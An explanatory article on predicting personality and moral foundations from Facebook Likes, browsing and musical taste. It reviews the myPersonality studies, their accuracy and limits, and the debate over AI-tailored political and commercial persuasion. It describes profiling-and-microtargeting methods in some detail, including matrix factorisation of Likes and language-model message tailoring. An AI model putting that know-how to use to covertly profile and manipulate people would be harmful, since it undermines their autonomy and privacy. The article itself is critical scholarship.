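# Inferring Moral Values from Likes and Media Tastes, and Its Use in AI Persuasion and Recommendation

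## Facebook Likes, personality traits and moral foundations

Inferring moral values from Likes and media tastes means estimating what a person considers right and wrong from records of what they like, listen to, watch, read or visit online. The classic example is the Facebook Like, a user's public endorsement of a page for a musician, film, brand, restaurant or cause. Psychologists showed in 2013 that Likes predict politics, age and some personality traits better than chance, and sometimes much better. Researchers have more recently asked whether Likes also predict moral values, a question that matters to advertisers, political campaigns and builders of AI systems.

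A charity that wants support for cleaning up a river could use a statistical model to estimate a person's moral values from their Likes. If the model estimates that the person cares a great deal about purity, the charity could write an appeal about a sacred river fouled with filth instead of one about children falling ill. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, could also write the appeal. This procedure has three steps: guess a value, fit a message to it, and change what the reader thinks or does. Success at one step is no evidence of success at another. The guess may be good and the tailored appeal still work no better than a plain one. Tailoring may also work when a questionnaire has measured people's values but fail when a model guesses them, because some readers then get a message fitted to values they do not hold. Recommenders, the systems that select which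 posts, songs or films a user sees, can use the same guess to choose among existing items, so they don't need a written message.

### Personality traits

*Navigating pathways to automated personality prediction* gives Funder's definition of personality as patterns of emotion, thought and behaviour that stay consistent across situations and over time. Psychologists usually describe these patterns with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and a taste for art and new ideas), conscientiousness (order and dependability), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress, which many researchers report in reverse as emotional stability). Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

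Researchers usually measure the Big Five with a questionnaire. Respondents rate how well a series of statements describes them, and researchers add up the ratings for each trait. The questionnaires vary widely in length. Volunteers in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a study of Facebook users, answered between 20 and 100 questions on a five-point scale. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, used a ten-item test with two statements per trait. Short questionnaires give noisy scores, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

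### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory tries to explain why moral judgement varies between cultures and political camps. Haidt and Joseph proposed it in 2004 after looking for concerns that appeared both in many societies' lists of virtues and in evolutionary explanations of social behaviour. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes five foundations. Care is concern for the vulnerable and for anyone who suffers harm. Fairness covers justice, rights and reciprocity. Loyalty covers patriotism, sacrifice for the group and vigilance against traitors. Authority covers obedience, respect and leaders' duty to protect those below them. Purity comes from disgust and the fear of contamination, and plays a large part in religious law.

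Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualising foundations because both locate moral value in the individual person. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these tie people into groups, roles and duties. The researchers tested whether American liberals and conservatives rely on the two groups differently. They asked people to rate how relevant various concerns were to their moral thinking, to judge moral statements, and to say how much money they would want for breaking a taboo. They also compared the vocabulary of sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly. The people who rated relevance had signed up on a research website, and 902 of the 1,613 called themselves liberal against 264 conservatives, so the sample did not represent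 the country. Later studies have nonetheless replicated the result several times.

The standard instrument is Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ, which has 30 scored items in two halves. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is an item for care, one of the individualising foundations. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements, also from 0 to 5. "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" is an item for authority, one of the binding foundations. Each foundation has six items, so scores range from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Two extra items help identify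 careless respondents. For example, someone who rates being good at math as extremely relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, partly because the original performed unevenly outside Western samples. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with contribution), so it measures six foundations.

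A personality trait describes how someone tends to feel and act, while a moral value is a standard by which that person judges conduct, including their own. An extravert enjoys company but need not think that solitary people are doing anything wrong, whereas a person who scores high on authority thinks that a disrespectful child has done something wrong. An advertiser can use someone's traits to choose a tone of voice and their values to choose which reasons to offer.

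In practice, the distinction between traits and values is less clear. Graham and colleagues describe foundations as the psychological systems that make some moral arguments more appealing than others, not as values or virtues. They also caution that when people rate what is relevant to their moral thinking, they are giving a theory of their own judgement, and may judge quite differently in actual cases. Calling an MFQ score a person's "values" is therefore convenient shorthand. Traits and values are also correlated, since liberals are on average more open to experience than conservatives and score lower on the binding foundations. Anything that predicts openness or politics will therefore predict MFQ scores to some degree, even without carrying any further information about morality.

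### From Likes to a predicted score

Later studies adopted their method from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that David Stillwell created in 2007 as a graduate student, in which people filled in a personality questionnaire and got feedback on their scores (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015, *myPersonality Project website*). Many also agreed to share their Facebook profiles. The 2013 study used data from 58,466 volunteers from the United States, who had an average of 170 Likes each. Their average age was 25.6, and 62% of those who gave a gender were women. Stillwell received revenue from the app, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

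The analysis begins with a table in which each row is a user and each column is one of 55,814 Likes. A cell contains 1 if the user has liked that page and 0 if not. The table has more than three billion cells, but only about ten million of them contain a 1, so 99.7% are zeros. In that form the table is nearly useless for prediction, because most pages have too few fans for a separate estimate of what liking each one indicates.

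To get around this, Kosinski and colleagues compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. It rewrites the user-by-Like matrix $M$ as a product of three smaller matrices, of which the analyst keeps only the part that accounts for most of the pattern:

$$M \approx U_{k}\,\Sigma_{k}\,V_{k}^{\top}, \qquad k = 100$$

Here $V_k$ describes 100 components, each a weighted mixture of Likes that tend to occur together, and $\Sigma_k$ holds the size of each component. $U_k$ gives every user a position on each component, which reduces tens of thousands of columns to 100 numbers per person. If fans of an obscure metal band usually like several better-known ones too, Likes for all these bands load on a common component, and a user who has liked only the obscure band still gets a score on it.

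Those 100 numbers, $C_1$ to $C_{100}$, go into an ordinary regression. For a quantity such as age or extraversion the predicted score is

$$\hat{y} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100}$$

and the computer picks the weights $\beta$ that bring the predictions closest to the scores the volunteers actually reported. For yes-or-no attributes, such as liberal or conservative, logistic regression does the same job and returns a probability. (For a few attributes with little data, including sexual orientation and drug use, the researchers kept 30 components.) A model with this many weights can fit quirks of the people used to build it, so the researchers divided the sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and rotated until every person had a prediction from a model built without them.

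The same procedure predicts moral foundations if MFQ scores replace the extraversion scores. A large group of people must still complete the questionnaire first, and the model can only predict what the questionnaire measured.

### How accurate the predictions were

Most results in this field use one of two statistics. The correlation, $r$, describes how closely predicted and measured scores move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If four people have measured extraversion scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. The model separates the two introverts from the two extraverts but reverses the order within each pair. Most correlations in this literature are lower. At $r = 0.4$, a person whom the model places one standard deviation above average will, on average, measure only 0.4 standard deviations above it, and the predictions account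 for 16% of the variation between people (the square of 0.4). If scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one with the higher prediction also has the higher measured score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For attributes with two categories, the usual statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers). It is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If a model gives three liberals probabilities of being liberal of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two conservatives 0.5 and 0.2, the liberal ranks higher in five of the six possible liberal-conservative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. For a scale such as care or purity, researchers first divide people into high and low scorers, then calculate how often the model ranks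 a high scorer above a low one.

Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. The AUROC was 0.93 for gender and, for sexual orientation, 0.88 among men and 0.75 among women. Scores for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes were between 0.65 and 0.73. The score for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21 was 0.60, slightly above chance.

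The paper's abstract reports that the model discriminates correctly on politics "in 85% of cases". Each case is a pair of people, one from each party, so the figure does not mean that the model labels 85% of individuals correctly. That share depends on the cut-off chosen and on the mix of people in the sample. Because 65% of the users with known politics were liberal, a rule that called everybody liberal would have been right about 65% of them, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

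The personality results were more modest. Correlations between predicted and measured scores were 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.30 for agreeableness, 0.30 for neuroticism and 0.29 for conscientiousness. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues compared the personality correlations with the questionnaire's test–retest reliability, which is the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions. For openness, the reliability was 0.50, close to the 0.43 achieved from Likes, and they concluded that a user's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score itself. This comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are. The questionnaire had 20 items for five traits, and a reliability of 0.50 is poor, so much of the closeness between the two figures comes from the weakness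 of the test. For the other four traits, the correlations were only about half the questionnaire's reliability.

The predictions seldom relied on Likes that were obviously related to the attribute. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and the model relied on popular pages that were each mildly informative, such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. The best predictors of high intelligence included Likes for thunderstorms and curly fries. A single Like could also be associated with several attributes. People who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and were more often Democrats, more often African American, and a little younger than average. Predictions from Likes always mix character with background in this way, which matters a good deal when predicting moral values.

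In a subsample of 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, predictions from a single random Like were better than chance. More Likes improved the predictions, with diminishing returns.

In the 2013 paper, Kosinski and colleagues also sketched an early version of matching, which means writing or choosing a message to fit the recipient's traits or values. They suggested that an online insurance advertisement might stress security to neurotic users and potential threats to emotionally stable ones, but did not test the idea. They also warned that companies, governments or a user's friends could infer things the user never meant to share, without consent or notice, and that such a prediction could endanger someone even when it was wrong.

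### Computers against friends and family

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. It compared a model's predictions, based on the volunteers' Facebook Likes, with judgements by their Facebook friends. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' judgements correlated at 0.49. The model also predicted some other outcomes better than the friends did, including substance use and political attitudes.

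Parker (2015) reports in *Michal Kosinski*, an article for Stanford's business school, that the study's model needed 10 Likes to judge a user's personality better than a work colleague could. It needed 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The computer's lead over friends is smaller than the headline suggests. In the two-person bet described above, a correlation of 0.56 wins about 69 times in 100 and one of 0.49 about 66 times. The comparison also favoured the computer. Friends answered ten questions about each person, while the self-ratings used as the standard came from a hundred, and the researchers had fitted the model to self-ratings, whereas friends had no such training. The 0.56 is also high for this study. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and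 Montag, 2020) lists the study's results for each trait among 1,919 users, which range from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness and average about 0.43.

A much wider comparison, *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), favours human judges instead. It pooled studies of human judges covering 24,124 people and found that their judgements agreed with self-reports at between 0.38 (neuroticism) and 0.57 (openness). Across 42 studies of computer prediction, the figure was 0.30. The humans and computers were not assessing the same people, and the computer studies used everything from videos to smartphone records, so this does not overturn the 2015 result within its own setting. But that result now looks like a favourable case for the computer, and the claim that computers know people better than their friends do does not hold as a general rule.

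### What later studies found on average

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have tested whether the 2013 correlations were typical. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, covered social media in general and found correlations from 0.29 to 0.40. Marengo and Montag included only predictive models built on Facebook data. Across 23 studies, they found an overall correlation of 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.43. The table compares their estimates for each trait with the 2013 results. The full set of estimates from the 2018 analysis is taken from a summary by Panfilova and Turdakov (2024), in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

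| Trait | Kosinski and colleagues, Likes only | Azucar and colleagues, social media | Marengo and Montag, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three results agree closely, but they are not all independent. Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used data from myPersonality, the same app that supplied the 2013 paper. Most of the participants were English speakers. Results also varied widely between studies, even among those that used myPersonality data, probably because researchers extracted different information and modeled it differently.

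Combining several kinds of data, such as Likes and posted text, raised accuracy, as did including demographic facts such as age and gender. Using Likes rather than another kind of data made no significant difference. Marengo and Montag judged predictions at this level of accuracy useful for describing groups but too weak for assessing individuals. Two short personality questionnaires that measure the same trait typically correlate at around 0.75, more than twice the average correlation for Facebook predictions.

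Any single taste is a weak predictor of personality. Marengo and Settanni sorted ten years of page Likes from 601 Italian users into 20 broad interests and correlated each interest with each trait. The strongest correlations were about 0.10 to 0.15 in size. More open people liked somewhat more pages about theatre, festivals and the arts, extraverts liked somewhat more pages about nightclubs and restaurants, and conscientious people had fewer Likes of nearly every kind. Agreeableness and emotional stability had no notable link with any interest. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 come from combining many of these weak links, so a model needs a long record of a person's tastes to reach them.

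### Access to Likes since 2018

In 2013 Likes were public by default, and an outside researcher with a popular app could collect millions of them. That ended in 2018, the year of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of harvesting data from some 50 million Facebook profiles. Facebook began to cut off access to Facebook and Instagram data on 4 April, although Bastos and Walker (2018) point out that it had imposed several limits on researchers in February, before the story broke. Also in April, Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the myPersonality data with other scholars because, they said, vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

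Facebook then banned the app itself in August. In *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) said on the company's behalf that myPersonality had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies with only limited protections. He promised that Facebook would notify the roughly four million people who had shared their data with the app. According to BBC News' *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* (2018), Stillwell replied that Facebook had known for years how researchers were using the data, which by then had contributed to more than 45 published studies.

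Researchers continued to collect Likes with users' consent for a time. Marengo and Settanni gathered Likes and questionnaire answers from 2,349 consenting Italian users between March and June 2018, through an app that Facebook had reviewed. Their sample was respectable for a psychology study, but about a twenty-fifth the size of the one in the 2013 paper. The myPersonality app was mainly active before 2012, so its records reflect users' tastes from that period. Facebook's restrictions applied to outsiders, and the company kept its own records. Many other firms hold browsing histories, search queries and purchase records, which Kosinski and colleagues argued in 2013 carry much the same information as Likes.

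## Four views of what can be inferred and what follows

Researchers disagree about how much anyone could do with records of people's likes and media tastes, and about whether anyone should. Some think that tastes reveal values, and that AI makes this a practical way to influence people. Sceptics reply that tastes are weak evidence of values and that tailoring adds little to a good general message. Some lawyers and philosophers object to profiling whether or not the profile is accurate. Others want systems to learn users' values in order to serve them, or to help people who disagree understand each other. Several researchers hold parts of more than one view. Sandra Matz, a Columbia psychologist, is a leading advocate of the idea that psychological targeting works. She also hopes it will help people make better decisions and warns that it could be used to exploit them.

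### Tastes give away values, and AI can use them

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that different arguments convince different people. Laboratory experiments had suggested that messages work better when they fit the recipient's psychology, but a campaign cannot get millions of people to fill in a questionnaire before it shows them an advertisement. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes, though not by personality, so the researchers calculated the average personality score of the people who liked each page, picked pages with extreme averages, and aimed advertisements at their fans. For instance, an advertiser could reach introverts through fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, who tended to be introverted. Advertisements matched to the audience's personality did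 better overall, and the researchers think their results understate what is possible, since they used a single Like per person and a company could use a whole history.

Those advertisements fitted personality traits. The case for expecting the same of moral values is that tastes, identities and beliefs cluster. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this clustering in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. People make friends with others like themselves, and often live and work among them. Where someone lives can affect both what they drive and how they vote. People also learn which things go together by watching others, so a pickup truck or a latte can come to suggest unrelated opinions. An innocuous preference can then reveal a conviction that the person has never stated. However, Lee and colleagues studied party allegiance, so extending their argument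 to moral foundations such as care or purity means assuming either that these are part of the clustering too, or that a guess about someone's politics is close enough to a guess about their morals.

Language models make the guessing easier. A model built on Likes needs a large training sample, which few outsiders can now collect. Lee and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned many links between culture and politics from web text. Someone with no training data and little statistical skill can give it a person's posts and ask for a guess.

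Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, describe the persuader's problem as one of "identification-customization", which means guessing what a person is like and fitting a message to them. An accurate profile of every voter is of little use to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, and so are fifty versions of an advertisement if the campaign can't tell who should get which. A good salesperson does both, but only for one customer at a time, while mass advertising reaches millions with little tailoring. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, argues in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that AI could remove this trade-off between tailoring and reach, and calls the result "the industrialization of influence".

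Conventional targeting is also limited because, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) points out, it allows no dialogue. A chatbot can answer objections and change its arguments as it goes. Teeny notes that people also confide in chatbots, so chat histories may be very revealing, and that a chatbot could prompt users for details that would help an advertiser. Such details matter because broad categories mislead. An advertiser might assume that a science-fiction fan will enjoy a fantasy film, when this fan can't stand dragons and elves. Teeny does not think fully personalised persuasion has arrived. For now, AI is more useful for choosing whom to target than for rewriting the message for each person, and a message that seems to draw on too much personal information may put people off.

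### The argument from scale

Someone who accepts that tailoring makes little difference to any one reader can still worry about its total effect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) make this argument in the most detail, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. They asked volunteers to rate political advertisements that fitted their level of openness more or less closely, and found small effects. They then simulated 100,000 readers. If an advertisement fitted perfectly instead of missing by a typical amount, 2,490 more readers (about 2.5%) would rate it above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Going from the worst fit to the best raised that increase to 11,405. They argue that shifts of this size could change a result, because fractions of a percentage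 point often decide elections. Language models also make tailoring almost free, so even a small gain would be worthwhile for a campaign.

The simulation counts people who would call an advertisement persuasive, which is very different from counting people who would change their vote. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but at that level the ratings can still differ considerably from attitudes or intentions. The simulation also uses a poorly fitting advertisement as the comparison, whereas a campaign's alternative is usually a good general one.

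Scale multiplies the effect of general messages too. Among ten million readers, tailoring that wins over an extra 0.1% gains 10,000 people, while a better general message that wins over an extra 1% gains 100,000. Scale would therefore make even a small benefit from tailoring worth having, but it isn't evidence that the benefit exists or that it outweighs other ways of improving a campaign. Rival campaigns with the same tools might also cancel out each other's gains. Simchon and colleagues doubt that rivals would be evenly matched, because the gains should go mostly to whoever can already deliver targeted messages to very large populations.

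### The signal is weak and tailoring adds little

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, point to an assumption that all targeting makes: different people must respond differently to different messages. They cite research suggesting that this is rare in politics, where a message that persuades one group tends to persuade others by a similar amount. If $\tau_i(m)$ is how far message $m$ moves person $i$, the most that targeting can add is

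$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m \tau_i(m)\Big] - \max_m \mathbb{E}\big[\tau_i(m)\big]$$

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best overall. If the same message works best on everyone, the gain is zero, however accurate the profiles are.

An example with invented numbers shows how errors in the profiles make things worse. Half the audience cares most about harm and half about purity, and a campaign has written an appeal for each group. The figures show how many points each appeal adds to support.

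| | Readers who care most about harm | Readers who care most about purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care appeal | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Purity appeal | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The campaign can send everyone the care appeal and gain 5 points. If it knew every reader's group, it could send each group its own appeal and gain 5.5. If it guesses right for only 75% of each group, it gains 5, the same as without profiling. At 65% it gains 4.8, so profiling makes the result worse.

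A careful campaign could avoid that loss by using the care appeal whenever it was unsure of a reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly argues that personalisation only adds options, so asking whether it can ever help tells us little. This is right in principle, but a campaign has to know how reliable its guesses are and how each group responds to each message, and it seldom knows either.

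Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, one of the few teams to have tried to predict moral foundations from online behaviour, give reasons to doubt the guesses themselves. In *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours* (2019), they found morals much harder to predict than gender or age, and warned that such data are still far from revealing people's psychology. They suggest that extraversion shows up in behaviour a computer can count, such as frequent communication, whereas fairness can take many forms depending on what provokes it. People also express moral views more clearly in words than in their choice of websites. The predictions may be weak partly because the team knew which sites people had visited but not which pages. Someone who expects AI to do better could reply that chat histories, unlike browsing records, contain people's own words.

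Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, tailor messages to people's demographics and politics, and found no advantage over the model's best general message. They offer three explanations. The most persuasive case for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or its training may have pushed it towards the most common opinion in each group, so that it writes to a stereotype and puts real people off. Better training could fix the last two problems, so only the first explanation would hold for every future model.

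Teeny and Matz objected that the result does not settle whether AI can improve personalised persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) repeats a related argument that tailoring should use personality traits or moral foundations because these are more informative than demographic facts. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their study was not conclusive and said they expected other experiments to find some advantage from tailoring. Both pairs therefore think that tailoring can work, and differ mainly on how often it will work and how much it will add.

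Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a rival account in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which attributes much of AI's persuasiveness to the number of facts and pieces of evidence that a model can bring into a conversation. Personalisation added less than half a percentage point on average, and telling models to use moral reframing worked less well than just telling them to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) likewise found no clear gain from customised messages over a single general one. AI persuasion could still be harmful, because the methods that made models more persuasive in the Hackenburg study also made their claims less accurate. This is a reason for regulators to worry about false claims before they worry about profiles.

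Some sceptics also question the field evidence for psychologically targeted advertising. In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the experiments by Matz and colleagues did not randomly assign users to advertisements. Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw each advertisement, so people who saw matched advertisements may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones.

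### Profiling is a wrong even when the guess is false

None of this reassures people who object to the practice itself. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. People can see what is happening when persuasion offers them reasons to weigh or coercion takes away their acceptable options, but manipulation works without their noticing, typically by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Online systems make this easier because they gather information that reveals each person's weaknesses and can change what each person sees. Susser and colleagues argue that the main harm is to autonomy, because people act on reasons that somebody else has arranged for them, towards ends they may not share.

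In the example of the charity and the polluted river, a woman who gets the purity appeal does not know that her neighbour saw one about sick children, or why the two differ. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) objects that political messages of this kind use personal information in ways that stretch the idea of informed consent, and that they escape public scrutiny because only their targets see them.

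Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and ethics at Oxford, object at an earlier stage, before anyone has written a message. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that people have some control over the data they provide but very little over the conclusions companies draw from those data. They propose extra protection against high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

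Accuracy is relevant only to the last of these requirements. An insurer that could infer purity scores perfectly from playlists would still have to explain why anyone's taste in music should affect their premium. Inferred moral values are also unusually hard to check, because even a person's own answers to the MFQ partly reflect a theory about themselves. Better prediction would produce fewer false descriptions that others act on and their subjects never get to correct, but it would also expose more of what people may have chosen to keep private.

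Accuracy is still relevant. Wachter and Mittelstadt include reliability among their requirements, and under Susser and colleagues' definition, an appeal that influences nobody is at most an attempt at manipulation. Matz and colleagues give the example of an online casino that aims advertisements at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. Such a casino does more harm when it identifies those people more accurately.

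A harder objection is that people tailor their arguments all the time. A daughter who wants her father to stop driving may talk about his duty to other road users because she knows that duty matters to him. Few would call that manipulation, and appealing to values someone really holds looks more like giving them a reason than exploiting a weakness. Critics of profiling can answer that the father, unlike the charity's reader, knows who is talking to him and roughly what she knows about him, and can argue back.

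A label can address the secrecy of microtargeting, but *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports that warnings leave at least some of the effect in place. This could mean that the messages were persuading people fairly all along, or that a warning is too weak a protection. Simchon and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because awareness does little to correct the imbalance of information and power between platforms and users.

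### Systems should learn values in order to serve people

Recommenders already act on guesses about what people want, usually based on clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue that this behaviour is a poor stand-in for what people value. Someone may click on political quarrels every evening and still wish they had seen fewer. A platform can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, because it has to show some post first. Stray and colleagues want designers to decide openly which values a system should support, measure whether it does, and give users and others affected a say.

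They use "values" broadly, to include wellbeing and control over one's own experience. A system can ask users about their values, so their case does not depend on guessing anyone's moral foundations from Likes. Asking largely avoids the objection about consent, but many users ignore surveys and settings, so a designer who wants to serve everyone will be tempted to infer the values of those who do. Kalimeri and colleagues are cautious about accuracy but hope that inferred values will eventually lead to fairer personalised services and more effective public campaigns. Matz and colleagues suggest that a health service could direct people with early signs of depression to professional advice or self-help material.

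Supporters of moral reframing aim instead to help people who disagree find common ground. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) argue that political arguments often fail because each side appeals to its own moral concerns. A liberal who defends a policy as fair may not persuade a conservative who cares more about loyalty, even if the policy could also be defended as good for the country. An argument based on the listener's values lets them support the policy without giving up their beliefs. The speaker also has to take those values seriously enough to argue from them. A critic might reply that a speaker who appeals to loyalty without caring about it is insincere, and that an automated system can produce the argument without anyone understanding the other side.

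Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, similarly want platforms to favour, in their rankings, content that increases trust and understanding across a divide, such as posts that people who usually disagree all find valuable. This can conflict with serving each user's own values. A feed that shows patriots and egalitarians more of the content that matches their values may please both groups but leave them with less in common. Teeny told Kellogg Insight that a language model can act like a "tireless therapist" who keeps reaffirming a person's interests and beliefs. He also worries that AI could pick out only the statement that best suits a voter's values from the hundreds a politician has made. That voter would feel well served but know less about the politician.

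The same technique can direct people to a doctor or a casino, so anyone who wants value-aware systems has to say who sets the goal and how users can reject it.

### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement is about six questions. Evidence could change people's minds on all of them, although the question about consent is partly a matter of principle.

1. How accurately do cultural traces predict moral foundations? Predictions almost as good as a repeat of the questionnaire, in a sample that resembled the general population, would undermine the sceptics. If models still did badly with years of chat histories to work from, the claim that tastes give away values would be in trouble.

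2. Do the predictions add anything to age, gender, religion and politics? If they don't, a campaign that already has those facts gains nothing from a record of someone's tastes, and "tastes reveal values" means little more than "tastes reveal politics".

3. Does a matched message beat the best general one? Beating a mismatched message is not enough, since the mismatch may be doing the harm. Repeated wins over strong general messages would move Hackenburg and Margetts. Repeated ties, in experiments that measured moral foundations directly, would answer the objection that earlier studies had used the wrong information about people.

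4. Does any gain survive wrong guesses? In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so mistakes can cost more than a missed opportunity. The argument from scale needs a field trial in which a model guesses people's values, makes its usual errors, and still does better than a general message.

5. Do knowledge and consent remove the wrong? Critics of profiling would have less to object to if people who could see and correct their profiles, and could refuse them without penalty, still chose to keep them. If most people refused once they understood the practice, that would strengthen the case against it, whatever the accuracy.

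6. Do people benefit by their own standards? Supporters of value-aware systems need long trials in which users look back and endorse what they saw, and in which opponents come to understand each other better. Trials in which users were happier with their feeds but understood their opponents less would suggest that a system has to choose between serving people's values and bridging their disagreements.

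## How well tastes and browsing predict moral foundations

The main direct tests of whether cultural traces predict MFQ scores are one study of web browsing and phone apps and three studies of musical taste. In all four, predictions were modestly better than chance, and they were better for loyalty, authority and purity than for care and fairness. A model guessing whether each person scored in the upper or lower half on a foundation would be right for roughly 54% to 64% of people, depending on the study and the foundation, compared with 50% by chance. Kyriaki Kalimeri, a researcher at the ISI Foundation in Turin, is an author of all four studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

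### Why tastes might reflect moral values

*Entertainment Use and Political Ideology* (Long and Eveland, 2018) starts from affective disposition theory, which holds that people enjoy a story more when they morally approve of what happens in it. A viewer who values loyalty should get more pleasure from a film about a soldier who goes back for a comrade, and should choose more films like it. Those films may then make the viewer value loyalty more. Few pop songs have heroes and villains, but people use music more than other media to express who they are, and they treat a shared taste as a sign of belonging to a group. Musical tastes may therefore be well suited to inferring values.

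To test the idea, Long and Eveland collected the lyrics of 37,309 songs in ten genres from the Billboard charts of 2010 to 2015. They counted words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts moral vocabulary by foundation, listing "fight" and "peace" under care and "father" under authority. They scored each genre by how far its care and fairness words outweighed its loyalty, authority and purity words. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults which genres they liked and gave them a 20-item version of the MFQ. For each of the 970 people they analysed, the researchers calculated how far care and fairness outweighed loyalty, authority and purity, and compared this with the average lyric score of the genres that person liked.

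The two measures correlated at 0.18. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, race, religion, size of community and the number of genres a person liked, moral values explained only about an additional 1% of the variation in lyric scores. The true link may be stronger, because the method was crude. Every country fan got the same country score, whichever singers they preferred. Counting words also cannot distinguish a song that honours authority from one that mocks it, which may be why rap scored close to Christian music in its moral balance, even though many rappers openly reject authority.

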